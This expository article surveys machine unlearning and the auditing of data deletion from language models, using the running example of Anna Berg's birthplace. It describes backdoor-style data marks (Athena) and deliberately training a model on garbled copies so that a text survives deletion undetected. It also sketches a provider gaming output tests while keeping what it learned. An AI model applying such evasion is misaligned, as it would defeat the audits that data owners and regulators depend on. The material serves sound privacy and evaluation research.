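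When researchers deleted only exact matches from the training data, the retrained model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The strictest filter they tried deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This reduced the figure to about 1% but also removed 31% of the training data. The passages the model could still complete were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

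We can infer little about private facts from the 40% figure. Liu and colleagues looked up a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of each one in the training data. Several examples came from websites that reuse a template, including a genealogy site that uses the same wording to ask where each family came from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate. Berg's birthplace has far fewer near-copies. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model reconstructing a passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from, although their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

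They also showed that someone can deliberately teach a model a text without including it in the training data. They took recent texts, including part of a newspaper article, and trained models on up to 2,000 garbled copies of each, made, for example, by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete one of the original texts word for word. A provider who searched the training data for sentences from that text would find none, and so would have nothing to put in the forget set.

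### Which documents make up a fact?

To retrain, a provider needs a list of what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues show how hard this list is to write for Spider-Man. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue, and human figures might work, but the model would lose much of its usefulness. Similarly, when a person asks a provider to delete pictures of them, the provider has to decide whether that includes family photographs, or pictures with the person in the background.

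Even in a seemingly simpler case like Berg's birthplace, a forget set containing only the three documents that mention it may not be enough. If one web page says Berg was born in the same hospital as a cousin, and another says the cousin was born in Tromsø, a model trained on both could infer Berg's birthplace, though neither page gives it. Deleting either page would prevent this inference, so there are two possible forget sets, and the provider can't tell from Berg's request which to choose. Other documents may name her school, her relatives or her first running club, and each makes Tromsø a little more likely. No one can say exactly where this stops being knowledge about Berg and becomes general knowledge about Norway.

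The boundary is even less clear for dangerous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and that deleting all of high school chemistry would remove far too much.

*From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes an "ideal" forget set that contains the matching training documents plus every paraphrase and logical consequence of them, whether or not these appear in the training data. This reasonably describes what people want a model to forget, but it doesn't work as a instruction for retraining, because a provider can't leave out sentences that were never in the data. It is also unclear which consequences should count. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

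Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of forgetting a concept has a similar gap. It compares the model with one retrained without any examples of that concept, but they accept that nobody may be able to specify the complete set of examples in practice. They also say that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may not come from any particular subset of the data.

Researchers can measure how complete a forget set is in a controlled experiment. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compared several ways of building the set without access to the training data, using 20 fictional writers from the TOFU benchmark. Researchers had planted every fact about these writers, so the correct forget set was known to be 400 question-and-answer pairs. One method produced 757 pairs, and a check for invented facts cut these to 300. The check improved the overall match with the correct set, but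 if each of the 300 pairs covered one of the original 400, at least a quarter of the originals would still be missing.

People can also plant near-copies deliberately. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites experiments in which planted duplicates preserved a model's behaviour even after exact retraining. Someone who wanted a model to keep Berg's birthplace could post it in enough places that deleting the original three documents made no difference.

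### When one person's deletion exposes another

The retrained reference has a different problem when people can see the results before and after each deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) considers a curator who holds many people's records and publishes something computed from them, such as a statistic or a model. After each deletion request, the curator publishes an updated result. Under perfect retraining, the curator recomputes it from the remaining records.

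If the result is a sum, anyone can subtract the new sum from the old one to get the deleted number. Cohen and colleagues show that the updates can also expose people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose five people earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and the curator publishes the median, 50. The person earning 70 then deletes their record, leaving four. If the curator publishes the lower of the two middle values, the new result is 40, which is another person's salary.

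An exact median reveals one person's salary even if nobody deletes anything, so it would be fair to blame the median instead of the deletion. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that is safe to perform once:

1. The dataset contains half of a list of possible people, chosen at random. The attacker wants to know who is in it.
2. There is a fixed set of counting questions, each asking how many people from a certain group are in the dataset. Approximate answers to all the questions are enough to identify almost everyone.
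3. The curator has to answer only one small batch of these questions. The number of dummy records in the dataset determines which batch.
4. The attacker controls the dummy records and deletes them a few at a time. Each time the number falls far enough, the curator has to answer the next batch.

A curator who answers one batch can add enough noise to protect everyone and still be accurate. But if the curator stays accurate after every deletion, the attacker eventually collects answers to the whole set.

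According to the theorem, there is a task that a differentially private algorithm can perform accurately once, but for which perfect retraining lets an attacker reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting a small number of records. The number of deletions needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. Any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including the (ε, δ) certificate, therefore allows a procedure that leaks in this way.

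Cohen and colleagues designed the task to make the attack work, and few real systems would let dummy records decide which questions to answer. In their more natural example, the curator sorts numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Deleting a large number can make another record switch clusters, and if exactly one record switches, the attacker can calculate its value. In simulations this happened several times per run. Neither attack involves a language model, and both need many updated results. A provider that handled deletion requests in large batches would give an attacker far fewer results to compare.

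Cohen and colleagues' alternative definition protects the people whose records aren't deleted. A procedure is "undeleted-safe" if a simulator that has only the first published result and the values of the deleted records can convincingly imitate all the later results. An attacker who sees the real later results then learns nothing about the remaining people that they couldn't have worked out from the first result and the deleted values. Exact sums pass, because anyone who knows the first sum and the deleted numbers can calculate the new sum. Public bulletin boards also pass, although several earlier privacy definitions ruled out both. Exact medians fail. For functions like the median, they suggest publishing a noisy summary of the data once, and then updating it using only the deleted values.

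This definition can't replace the retrained reference, because it doesn't require anything to be forgotten. As Cohen and colleagues observe, a curator who published the median once and ignored every deletion request would satisfy it. The definition would protect other people from the effects of Berg's request without giving Berg any protection.

### The case for keeping the reference

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that a model that never trained on a person's data may still reveal private information about them. They would prefer a model that did train on the data but comes with a statistical guarantee that it won't reveal the information. Instead of comparing a model with a retrained one, they want to limit how often it produces unwanted outputs. They also object that a provider could forge evidence of retraining,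 because different data can produce the same weights.

Their claim that being close to a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs is too strong, because an (ε, δ) certificate limits outputs as well as weights, though only relative to those of a retrained model. They reason that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in what a model does. This is a good objection to methods that only minimise the distance between two sets of weights.

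Yoon and colleagues defend the retrained reference by arguing that unlearning never promised to stop a model from giving a particular answer. If the answer is also in data that the provider is allowed to use, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to give it. Someone who still wants the answer blocked is asking for a policy about outputs, which may be reasonable but needs a different name and test.

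They also describe a case that a test of outputs could easily miss. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The company could make the model refuse the original problems and pass a test based on them, while keeping the improvement. Comparing the model with one retrained without the solutions would show how much of its ability came from them. Rules about which answers to block can't show this, and there is no obvious alternative to retraining for isolating one party's contribution.

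The reply is strongest when a person objects to the use of their data. Bogen and colleagues accept that if the complaint is a lack of consent, removing the data may be enough, even if a model can still infer things about the person from data that other people agreed to share. On this view, Berg's claim may not cover a model working out her birthplace from her cousin's page. But the argument holds only if the provider had permission to use the retained data, which is doubtful for text collected from all over the web. It also does little for Berg if she minds strangers learning where she was born.

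Large models are expensive to retrain, so the reference usually doesn't exist. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy of the weights saved before training reached the forget set, and stating which one was used. Each substitute differs from the reference in other ways. A copy saved before training reached Berg's first document would also lack everything the model learned afterwards, so a difference between that copy and the unlearned model might have nothing to do with her.

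## What can statistical tests for traces of deleted data show?

Without a certificate or a retrained reference, an auditor can still look for traces of the deleted data in the model's behavior. The usual tool is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. Privacy researchers developed it as an attack, but an auditor can run it after a deletion request to check whether traces of the record remain.

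### Two groups of models and one ratio

Early membership tests used one threshold for every record. If the model gave the right answer with enough confidence, the tester concluded that it had trained on the record. But a decent language model will complete "The capital of Norway is" correctly whether or not it has seen that sentence, while a model that trained on Anna Berg's three documents may still give "Tromsø" a fairly low probability. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the test.

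The best-known test of this kind is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes it as the main benchmark for newer methods. For Berg's documents it would work like this:

1. Train a set of reference models on data similar to the provider's. Include the three documents in half of them and leave the documents out of the rest.
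2. Note the probability p that each model gives to "Tromsø" after the words "Anna Berg's birthplace is". Convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the scores fall roughly into a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the documents, and another to the scores of the models trained without them.
4. Calculate the same score for the provider's model. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.
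5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, conclude that the model trained on the documents.

Suppose the "with" curve is centred on a probability of 10% and the "without" curve on 1%, and both have a standard deviation of 1 on the converted scale. If the provider's model gives "Tromsø" a probability of 5%, the ratio is about 3. An auditor who started from even odds should now be about 75% sure that the model trained on the documents.

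By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test detects more than a likelihood-ratio test with the same rate of false alarms. But the lemma applies to the exact probabilities of producing the whole model, which nobody can calculate. LiRA replaces the model with a single score and the exact probabilities with two fitted curves, so a stronger test may exist.

It also needs a lot of training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes an "offline" version that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the tested model's score would be among their scores.

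LiRA in this form can catch a provider who ignored the request. It is less suited to a provider whose unlearning method only partly worked, because the resulting model may not resemble either group. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) therefore use a version they call U-LiRA. They train the first group of models on the record and then run the unlearning method on them. If the method works perfectly, the two curves coincide, the ratio is always 1, and the auditor can only guess.

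### Marking data in advance

Membership inference depends on whatever trace a record happens to leave. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) has users plant their own. Before handing over their images, a user changes four pixels in half of them and relabels those images with a class the user chooses. A model trained on these images learns to predict that class whenever the four changed pixels appear, and otherwise works normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor. For text, users replace four of the last fifteen words.

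After asking for deletion, the user sends the model 30 marked images and counts how often the model predicts the chosen class. The null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data. The test wrongly accuses an honest provider with probability α and wrongly clears a dishonest one with probability β.

On CIFAR-10, models trained on a user's data gave the chosen class for 95.7% of marked images, compared with 7.8% for models that were not, which is close to chance with ten classes. To keep the probability of accusing an honest provider (α) at or below 0.1%, the user should accuse the provider only when at least nine of the 30 answers are the chosen class. An honest provider would reach nine about 0.03% of the time, and the probability that a dishonest one would stay below nine (β) is 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Across six collections of images and text, β was never higher than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

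A provider who kept the marked data would almost never pass this test, so a pass is stronger evidence of deletion than it often is in other tests. Sommer and colleagues also tried a simple membership test on unmarked data, with the same 30 queries and α. On CIFAR-10, a dishonest provider would have passed that test about 95% of the time.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Chosen class if data kept | Chosen class if data deleted | β |
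|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Marks, provider removes half the marked images | 80.6% | 7.8% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Marks, provider uses the best defence tested | 59.4% | 7.3% | 0.0003 |
| Marks, provider removes 70% of the marked images | 25.2% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Membership test without marks | – | – | 0.95 |

The smallest values of β are unreliable because they are based on average success rates, and success rates differ between users. The marks worked even for a few users whose data the model had never trained on, probably because another user had chosen a similar mark and the same class. When Sommer and colleagues accounted for differences between users, the chance that a single CIFAR-10 user would wrongly conclude that a dishonest provider had deleted their data rose to 3.8%. The chance fell to 0.1% when two users pooled their results, and to below 0.001% with three.

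A provider can try to find the marks and remove them, as the table shows. Users can partly protect themselves by checking that their mark works before they ask for deletion. They also have to query the model anonymously, or the provider could answer them from a separate model that never saw their data. A provider might also train the marks away after the request but keep everything else the model learned from the user's data, and the test would then wrongly indicate that the data had been forgotten.

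None of this helps Berg, because she would have had to mark her data before training began, and the method needs at least a few tens of examples. With handwritten digits, a lone user with 50 marked examples would fail to detect a dishonest provider 3% of the time. Berg has only three documents, all written by other people. Sommer and colleagues suggest that a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission could recruit volunteers to plant marks and then request deletion. That would be a good check on whether a provider's deletion process works, but it would be evidence about Berg's documents only if the provider handles every request the same way.

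### A lower bound on ε

Another kind of audit uses membership inference to test a certificate's claim that unlearned models differ from retrained ones by no more than a limit set by ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside 4,500 training images from CIFAR-100 as candidates for deletion. In each run, they added a random half of these to the training data and left out the rest, trained a model, and then used the method under audit to unlearn the half they had added.

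The auditor sees only the unlearned model's outputs and has to guess which half each image belongs to. It picks the 1,500 images that seem most likely to have been unlearned and the 1,500 that seem most likely never to have been used in training, and makes no guess about the rest. The guesses rely on curves like LiRA's, fitted to 50 earlier runs. If the unlearning is perfect, half the guesses will be right on average.

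The number of right guesses gives a lower bound on ε. If ε were 1, there would be a less than 5% chance that the share of right guesses, averaged over ten runs, would exceed about 52%. An auditor who gets 60% right can therefore reject ε = 1 with 95% confidence, then repeat the calculation with larger values. The largest value the auditor can reject is the lower bound.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also ran the audit on lines spoken by characters in Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100, they tried choosing the candidates at random and choosing them from mostly different classes than the retained images.

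| Method | Shakespeare | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step plus noise | 4.18 | 142.5 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 0.17 | 79.5 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 16.06 | 81.5 | 84 |
| Certified noisy fine-tuning | not tested | about 0 | about 0 |

The Hessian-based method is similar to the Newton step that Guo and colleagues use, and its proof requires a convex loss, which the CIFAR-100 network doesn't have. The bound of 142.5, the highest in the table, is good evidence that the guarantee doesn't carry over to this network. Ten times more noise lowered the bound to 0.20 but also cut the model's test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

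The bound of 142.5 is large because it covers about 2,250 deleted images at once, and small leaks add up. By the audit's formula, it corresponds to guessing correctly about 71% of the time, which is a fairly modest leak for a single image.

The audit found almost nothing after gradient ascent on Shakespeare but a great deal on CIFAR-100. There was something to detect on Shakespeare, since fine-tuning on the retain set scored 16 on the same text. The ascent steps were 50 times larger on Shakespeare, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who reads that gradient ascent passed an audit should therefore check which data and settings were used.

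The audit's calculation also assumes that δ, the small allowance for rare events, is zero, but certificates based on Gaussian noise need a δ above zero. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that with 4,500 separate images, even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would make the bound meaningless. A bound of 142.5 therefore strictly refutes only a claim with δ = 0, and formally refuting a certificate with a larger δ would need a different calculation. In practice, though, an auditor who reliably gets 71% of 3,000 guesses right could nearly always tell which of two opposite halves the method had unlearned, and a strong certificate rules that out.

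### What a low bound means

A high lower bound is evidence against a method, but a low one may just mean the test was weak. The certified method in the table is Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning, and its bound stayed at about zero even when the certificate was set to ε = 100,000. A certificate that loose allows practically anything, so the result doesn't usefully confirm it.

The test also could not have contradicted the certificate. Noise hides the trace of a single image, so for this method Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the 4,500 candidates into six groups of 750 and put three groups into each run. There are only 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so a correct guess isn't very surprising. By the audit's formula, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a lower bound of about 3.2. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the method leaks far less than its certificate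 allows or leaks in a way this test can't detect.

To see how much of the gap came from the test, they turned to two small convex problems, where the effect of the noise is easier to analyse. At a nominal ε of 100, the bounds were about 10 on one problem and 2 on the other, closer to the certificates but still well below them. The number of test points prevented the main version of the test from giving a bound above about 10.

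Rewind-to-Delete also got low bounds. But its proof requires full-batch steps, and the CIFAR-100 model that Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained this way reached an accuracy of only about 4%, so it had learned little that it could forget.

Even a strong audit of this kind tests the algorithm, not a particular delivered model. Each run trains a new model and unlearns a new random set of images. A single entry in the table required 50 runs to fit the curves and ten to make the guesses. At 45 minutes to an hour per run, that took roughly 45 to 60 hours of computing for a small network. The result measures how well the method works when the auditor runs it on randomly chosen images. Berg can't learn from it whether the provider ran the method on her documents, or whether the chatbot she is talking to uses the resulting model.

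*TAPE* (2025) avoids the repeated training by comparing the provider's own model before and after unlearning. It uses the difference to estimate how much information about the deleted data was removed. This estimate does apply to the delivered model, but the auditor needs both versions and some reason to trust that they are genuine. A large change also isn't enough to show that the data was forgotten, because a model can change a lot without becoming similar to one retrained without that data.

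### Records behind the average

Hayes and colleagues argue that many published evaluations make unlearning look more private than it is, because they use a single rule for all records and report an average. The researchers trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each classifier, they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, all from the same class, producing 10,240 unlearned models.

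The baseline was a common test that learns a single rule for telling unlearned images from images the model never saw. It was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning, but less than 55% of the time after the two strongest unlearning methods. Since guessing gives 50%, a developer might conclude that almost nothing was left. U-LiRA did better against nearly every method. For each image, it fitted separate curves using 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it. Many of the unlearned models were easy to tell from retrained ones.

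Using one rule for every photograph can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose models that never saw a certain clear photograph of a dog are 95% confident of the right class, while models that unlearned it are 85% confident. For a blurry photograph, the figures are 20% and 40%. A rule that treats high confidence as a sign of training would wrongly pick out the models that never saw the clear photograph. With separate curves for each photograph, the auditor could tell the two groups of models apart in both cases.

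Average accuracy also hides how the risk is distributed. A test that identifies 20 of 200 images every time and guesses on the other 180 will be right 55% of the time. A test that is right 55% of the time on every image will have the same average, though it poses a small risk to everyone rather than a severe risk to 20 people.

Hayes and colleagues found a large spread of this kind. Several methods made some of the deleted images harder to detect and others easier, partly because a model unlearns different images at different speeds. Whenever the provider stops, some images are still recognisable, and the model may perform worse on others than if it had never been trained on them, which is also detectable. The researchers tried a simple way of choosing the stopping point separately for each image, but it didn't help.

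Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for their data to be deleted. Two of the leading methods made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) tests deleted and retained records, and likewise finds that most existing methods don't protect them satisfactorily.

U-LiRA assumes a strong attacker who knows the training and unlearning programs and has plenty of similar data. Hayes and colleagues accept that such an attack may be unrealistic in most settings, but they argue that developers rarely say which attackers their method is supposed to stop, and that a privacy test should come as close as possible to the worst case. Testing near the worst case seems right for an audit, because an auditor with the provider's cooperation could have the same knowledge and data. For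 Berg, a useful audit would report the result for her own documents, or at least for the records that are easiest to detect.

### Large language models

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* adapts U-LiRA to language models and finds that an auditor can still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence. Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap between per-record tests and single-rule tests on Google's language model PaLM 2.

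It is much less clear that an auditor could do this for one person's documents in a chatbot's original training data, because of the cost. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. At that price, 20 reference models would cost more than $2 billion, and a provider with that much to spend could retrain the chatbot instead. The offline version of LiRA needs only the half of the reference models that are trained without the record, and an auditor could reuse them for many deletion requests, but they would still cost several times as much as retraining once. An auditor could train smaller reference models, but these probably memorise less than the chatbot does, so their curves might be in the wrong place.

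The trace may also be faint. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that LiRA's success is closely related to how much better a model does on its training data than on new data. Consistent with this, Sommer and colleagues' membership test mostly failed on two collections of handwritten characters, where the models did almost equally well on training examples and new ones. A language model that reads an ordinary web page once or twice among billions of others probably fits it only slightly better than a page it has never seen. The two curves for the newspaper's profile of Berg might then nearly coincide, and the test couldn't distinguish a provider who deleted the profile from one who ignored her.

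If the trace is that faint, Berg may have little to fear from a stranger trying to extract her profile. But she asked for the profile to be removed, and a test that can't detect the trace can't show that anyone removed the profile.

Models memorise text more easily when it appears many times, but the test can't detect a copy that nobody has found. An overlooked forum post would be in the training data of both groups of reference models, so, as with a certificate, the provider's model could pass while still revealing Berg's birthplace.

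Berg would struggle to run even the simplest version herself. The test needs the probability the model assigns to "Tromsø", which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't show. She could estimate that probability by asking the same question many times, but she would still have no reference models to compare it with.

### What an audit reveals about other people

An audit can also leak information about people who did not request deletion. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a provider who may carry out only part of the unlearning update, and an auditor who follows the agreed procedure but wants to learn who else is in the training data. The auditor knows the forget set and can only query the model.

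The leak occurs because similar records pull the weights in nearly the same direction. If the provider does half the update, the weights are still off in the direction the deleted records pulled them. If this noticeably changes the answer to a question, that answer will also depend on whether a similar retained record was in the data. In Berg's case, questions that detect leftovers of her profile might also reveal whether the model trained on the same newspaper's profile of another runner.

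For convex models, Tang and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows,

advantage ≥ κ × (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate),

with κ capped at 1. The advantage measures how well the auditor can tell whether a particular retained record was in the training data, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The two error rates describe how well the audit catches a dishonest provider. If the auditor learns nothing about the retained record and κ is above zero, the two error rates must add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

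The factor κ is larger when the retained record changes the model in the same direction as the forget set, and when its effect is strong compared with the forget set's. It is also larger when the provider has done most of the update, because the auditor then needs more sensitive questions to detect the rest.

In their experiments with a simple classifier, κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed records when the forget set was no more than a tenth of the data. An audit with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would give the auditor an advantage of at least 0.18 on such a record. Someone guessing whether the record was in the data could then be right 59% of the time instead of 50%. For most retained records κ was close to zero, and as more records were deleted it shrank roughly with the square root of their number. The privacy risk therefore falls mainly on a few people who resemble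 whoever asked for deletion, and it is highest for small requests like Berg's.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on purchase records and CIFAR-10 images. As the auditor asked more questions, it got better at both catching partial unlearning and identifying retained records. Ten random questions were enough to catch a provider who had done only a tenth of the unlearning. Adding noise to the model's answers didn't improve the trade-off, because the auditor could compensate by asking more questions. In principle, an auditor could choose questions that reveal nothing about the retained records, but it would have to know those records first.

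This isn't a reason to abandon audits. When an auditor sees only the model's ordinary outputs, any customer with the same access could learn the same things. An audit adds risk when the auditor gets exact probabilities or many more queries than the public, and LiRA and most of the other tests need at least one of these.

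## What can questioning a language model show?

With only a chat window, Anna Berg can still ask the model "Where was Anna Berg born?", read the answer and ask again. The standard benchmarks for unlearning in language models work much the same way, but they use more questions and a program to mark the answers.

### One answer or many

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and a decoding rule picks one. Suppose that each place name is one token and that, after unlearning, the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 40%, "Bergen" 25% and "Tromsø" 8%, with the rest spread over smaller places. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is the wrong answer, Oslo, so a test that uses it will count the birthplace as forgotten.

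Chatbots usually sample, which means picking a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one answer in twelve will be Tromsø. If ten people each ask once, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets the right answer.

Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the sampling. Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales, so Oslo goes from five times as likely as Tromsø to 25 times. At 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p cuts off unlikely tokens. The program keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, and samples only from those. With top-p at 0.6, it would keep Oslo and Bergen, and Tromsø could never appear.

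### Bounding the chance of a leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers and putting a confidence bound on the leak rate. The auditor asks one question n times, and a leak detector marks each answer as a leak or not. If S answers leak, then with confidence 1 − α the probability that the next answer leaks is at most

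B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the leak probability at which an auditor would see S or fewer leaks only a fraction α of the time. If nothing leaks, the formula simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n).

Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 samples and α = 0.01, which corresponds to 99% confidence. If none of the samples contains a leak, the upper bound on the probability of a leak is 0.45%. With one leak the bound is about 0.65%, and with ten it is about 2%.

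If the leak rate were at the 0.45% bound, the chance of at least one leak in the next 1,000 answers would be about 99%. At 95% confidence, the number of clean answers needed to establish a bound is roughly three divided by the target rate, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean answers.

The bound also applies to only one question at a time. An auditor who tests 300 questions at 99% confidence each should expect up to three of the bounds to be wrong. To be 99% sure that all 300 hold, the auditor has to divide α by 300, which raises the bound for a question with no leaks from 0.45% to about 1%.

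Some leaks are partial, as when an answer gives half of a deleted passage. For these, Scholten and colleagues give a second bound, which covers every possible threshold for what counts as a leak but is much looser. Even if none of 1,024 answers reaches a given threshold, the bound for that threshold is 4.7%.

They tried the yes-or-no version on a copy of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The detector counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding made the knowledge appear to be gone, but for 38% of the questions the bound was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a bound that high requires roughly 80 leaking answers, so sampling uncertainty alone doesn't explain it. However, the experiment didn't include a comparison model retrained without Harry Potter, and some keyword matches may have been guesses.

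### The worst of k answers

Someone who wants a deleted fact can keep asking. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the worst answer in a batch. If S₁ to S_k are the leak scores of k sampled answers, each between 0 and 1, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where E is the average over repeated batches. With a yes-or-no detector and a leak probability of p, this is the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

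The estimate of the chance that at least one of k answers leaks uses 200 sampled answers per question. It is the share of all possible batches of k answers from that sample that include a leak. If c of the n sampled answers leak, that share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A question with two leaks in 200 answers scores 0.01 for k = 1 and 0.87 for k = 128.

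An average over single answers can miss leaks that appear only under sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues divided 400 questions into those an unlearned model answered wrongly under greedy decoding (81%) and those it answered correctly (19%). Under sampling, the leak rate rose from zero to 10.7% in the first group and fell from 100% to 62.4% in the second. The overall average barely changed, even though many questions that had looked safe now leaked.

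Most of the results come from three benchmarks. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious writers. Researchers train a model on all the questions and answers, then make it forget some of the writers. Because the writers don't exist, the model can't have read about them anywhere else. MUSE-News uses the same procedure of training and then forgetting, but with BBC news articles. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields including biology and cybersecurity.

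The experiment on TOFU unlearned information about 20 writers from a model with about a billion parameters, then sampled answers with temperature and top-p both set to 1. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Score on retained writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 writers | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
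| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to make the deleted answers less probable, and BLUR-NPO is a variant that weighs forgetting and retention differently. The entropy penalty, introduced by Scholten and colleagues, concentrates the probability on fewer answers, so that sampling rarely produces an unusual one. In their tests it reduced leaks, particularly when they also switched to greedy decoding whenever the model was confident. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the penalty alone, on a different model, and found no benefit.

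Leakage depended heavily on the sampling settings. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k, even at a temperature of 1. This makes sense, because if the most probable token has a probability of at least 20%, the program keeps only that token. Raising top-p to 1 brought the leaks back, even at a low temperature. A provider could therefore greatly reduce leaks by lowering top-p, without changing the weights, but anyone who downloaded the weights could raise it again.

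Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked at why rare leaks tend to be complete. Once sampling produces an unlikely first token, the rest of the answer can become much more likely. For example, one MUSE-News question is about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the two leaking answers they found, the unlearned model assigned a probability of about 18% to the first digit after the pound sign, then 64% and 86% to later characters.

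### A bus route that the model never read about

According to a news article in MUSE-News, a Polish bus operator changed the number of its route to Hel from 666 to 669. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked each model for the new number and sampled 64 answers at a temperature of 0.2. Three unlearned models that had given irrelevant text under greedy decoding each produced 669 at least once, as did the model retrained without the article.

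The retrained model had probably guessed 669, since the question gives the old number, which differs from it in one digit. In batches of 128 answers, the same model also correctly gave the number of jobs Vodafone planned to cut (11,000) and the amount of data some hackers had stolen (100 gigabytes). Those are round numbers and fairly easy to guess, though other articles in the retained data may also have mentioned them.

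So a leak in this sense doesn't prove that a model retained anything. The TOFU results also show this, because the retrained model wasn't trained on the 20 writers, yet its leak@128 was 0.622, higher than BLUR-NPO's. A deleted fact with only a few plausible values will nearly always turn up if someone asks often enough. If a model has learned only that Berg is Norwegian and gives Tromsø as the answer 2% of the time, Tromsø has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers.

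Counting the leaks is more informative than checking whether there was one. Suppose the unlearned model outputs Tromsø 8% of the time and a retrained one would output it 2% of the time. An auditor who samples 128 answers and flags the model if Tromsø appears six or more times will wrongly flag about 4% of models at the lower rate and miss about 5% of those at the higher rate. The 2% is hard to determine because the retrained model usually doesn't exist. The auditor could estimate it roughly by asking about invented Norwegians with similar biographies, which shows how often the model outputs Tromsø for someone absent from its training data.

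How much a rare leak matters also depends on what the person asking can do with it. Scholten and colleagues argue that leaking a password or social security number in a small fraction of answers can be as bad as leaking it often. That seems right for a password, because a thief can try each candidate until one works. A stranger who collects 128 answers about Berg, however, will see Oslo most often and Tromsø a few times, and can't tell which is true. For Berg, the share of answers that name Tromsø and whether it is the most common answer probably matter more than leak@128.

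### Training against the test

RULE, the method with almost no leaks on TOFU, is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own. It starts with an ordinary round of unlearning and then repeats three steps:

1. Sample 20 answers to each question in the forget set.
2. Use the leak detector to find the answers that still leak, and add them to the forget set.
3. Unlearn the enlarged forget set.

Three repetitions took about two hours. At 128 samples, the leak score was 0.041, compared with 0.835 for the method RULE was built on. The model also did slightly better than before on the retained writers.

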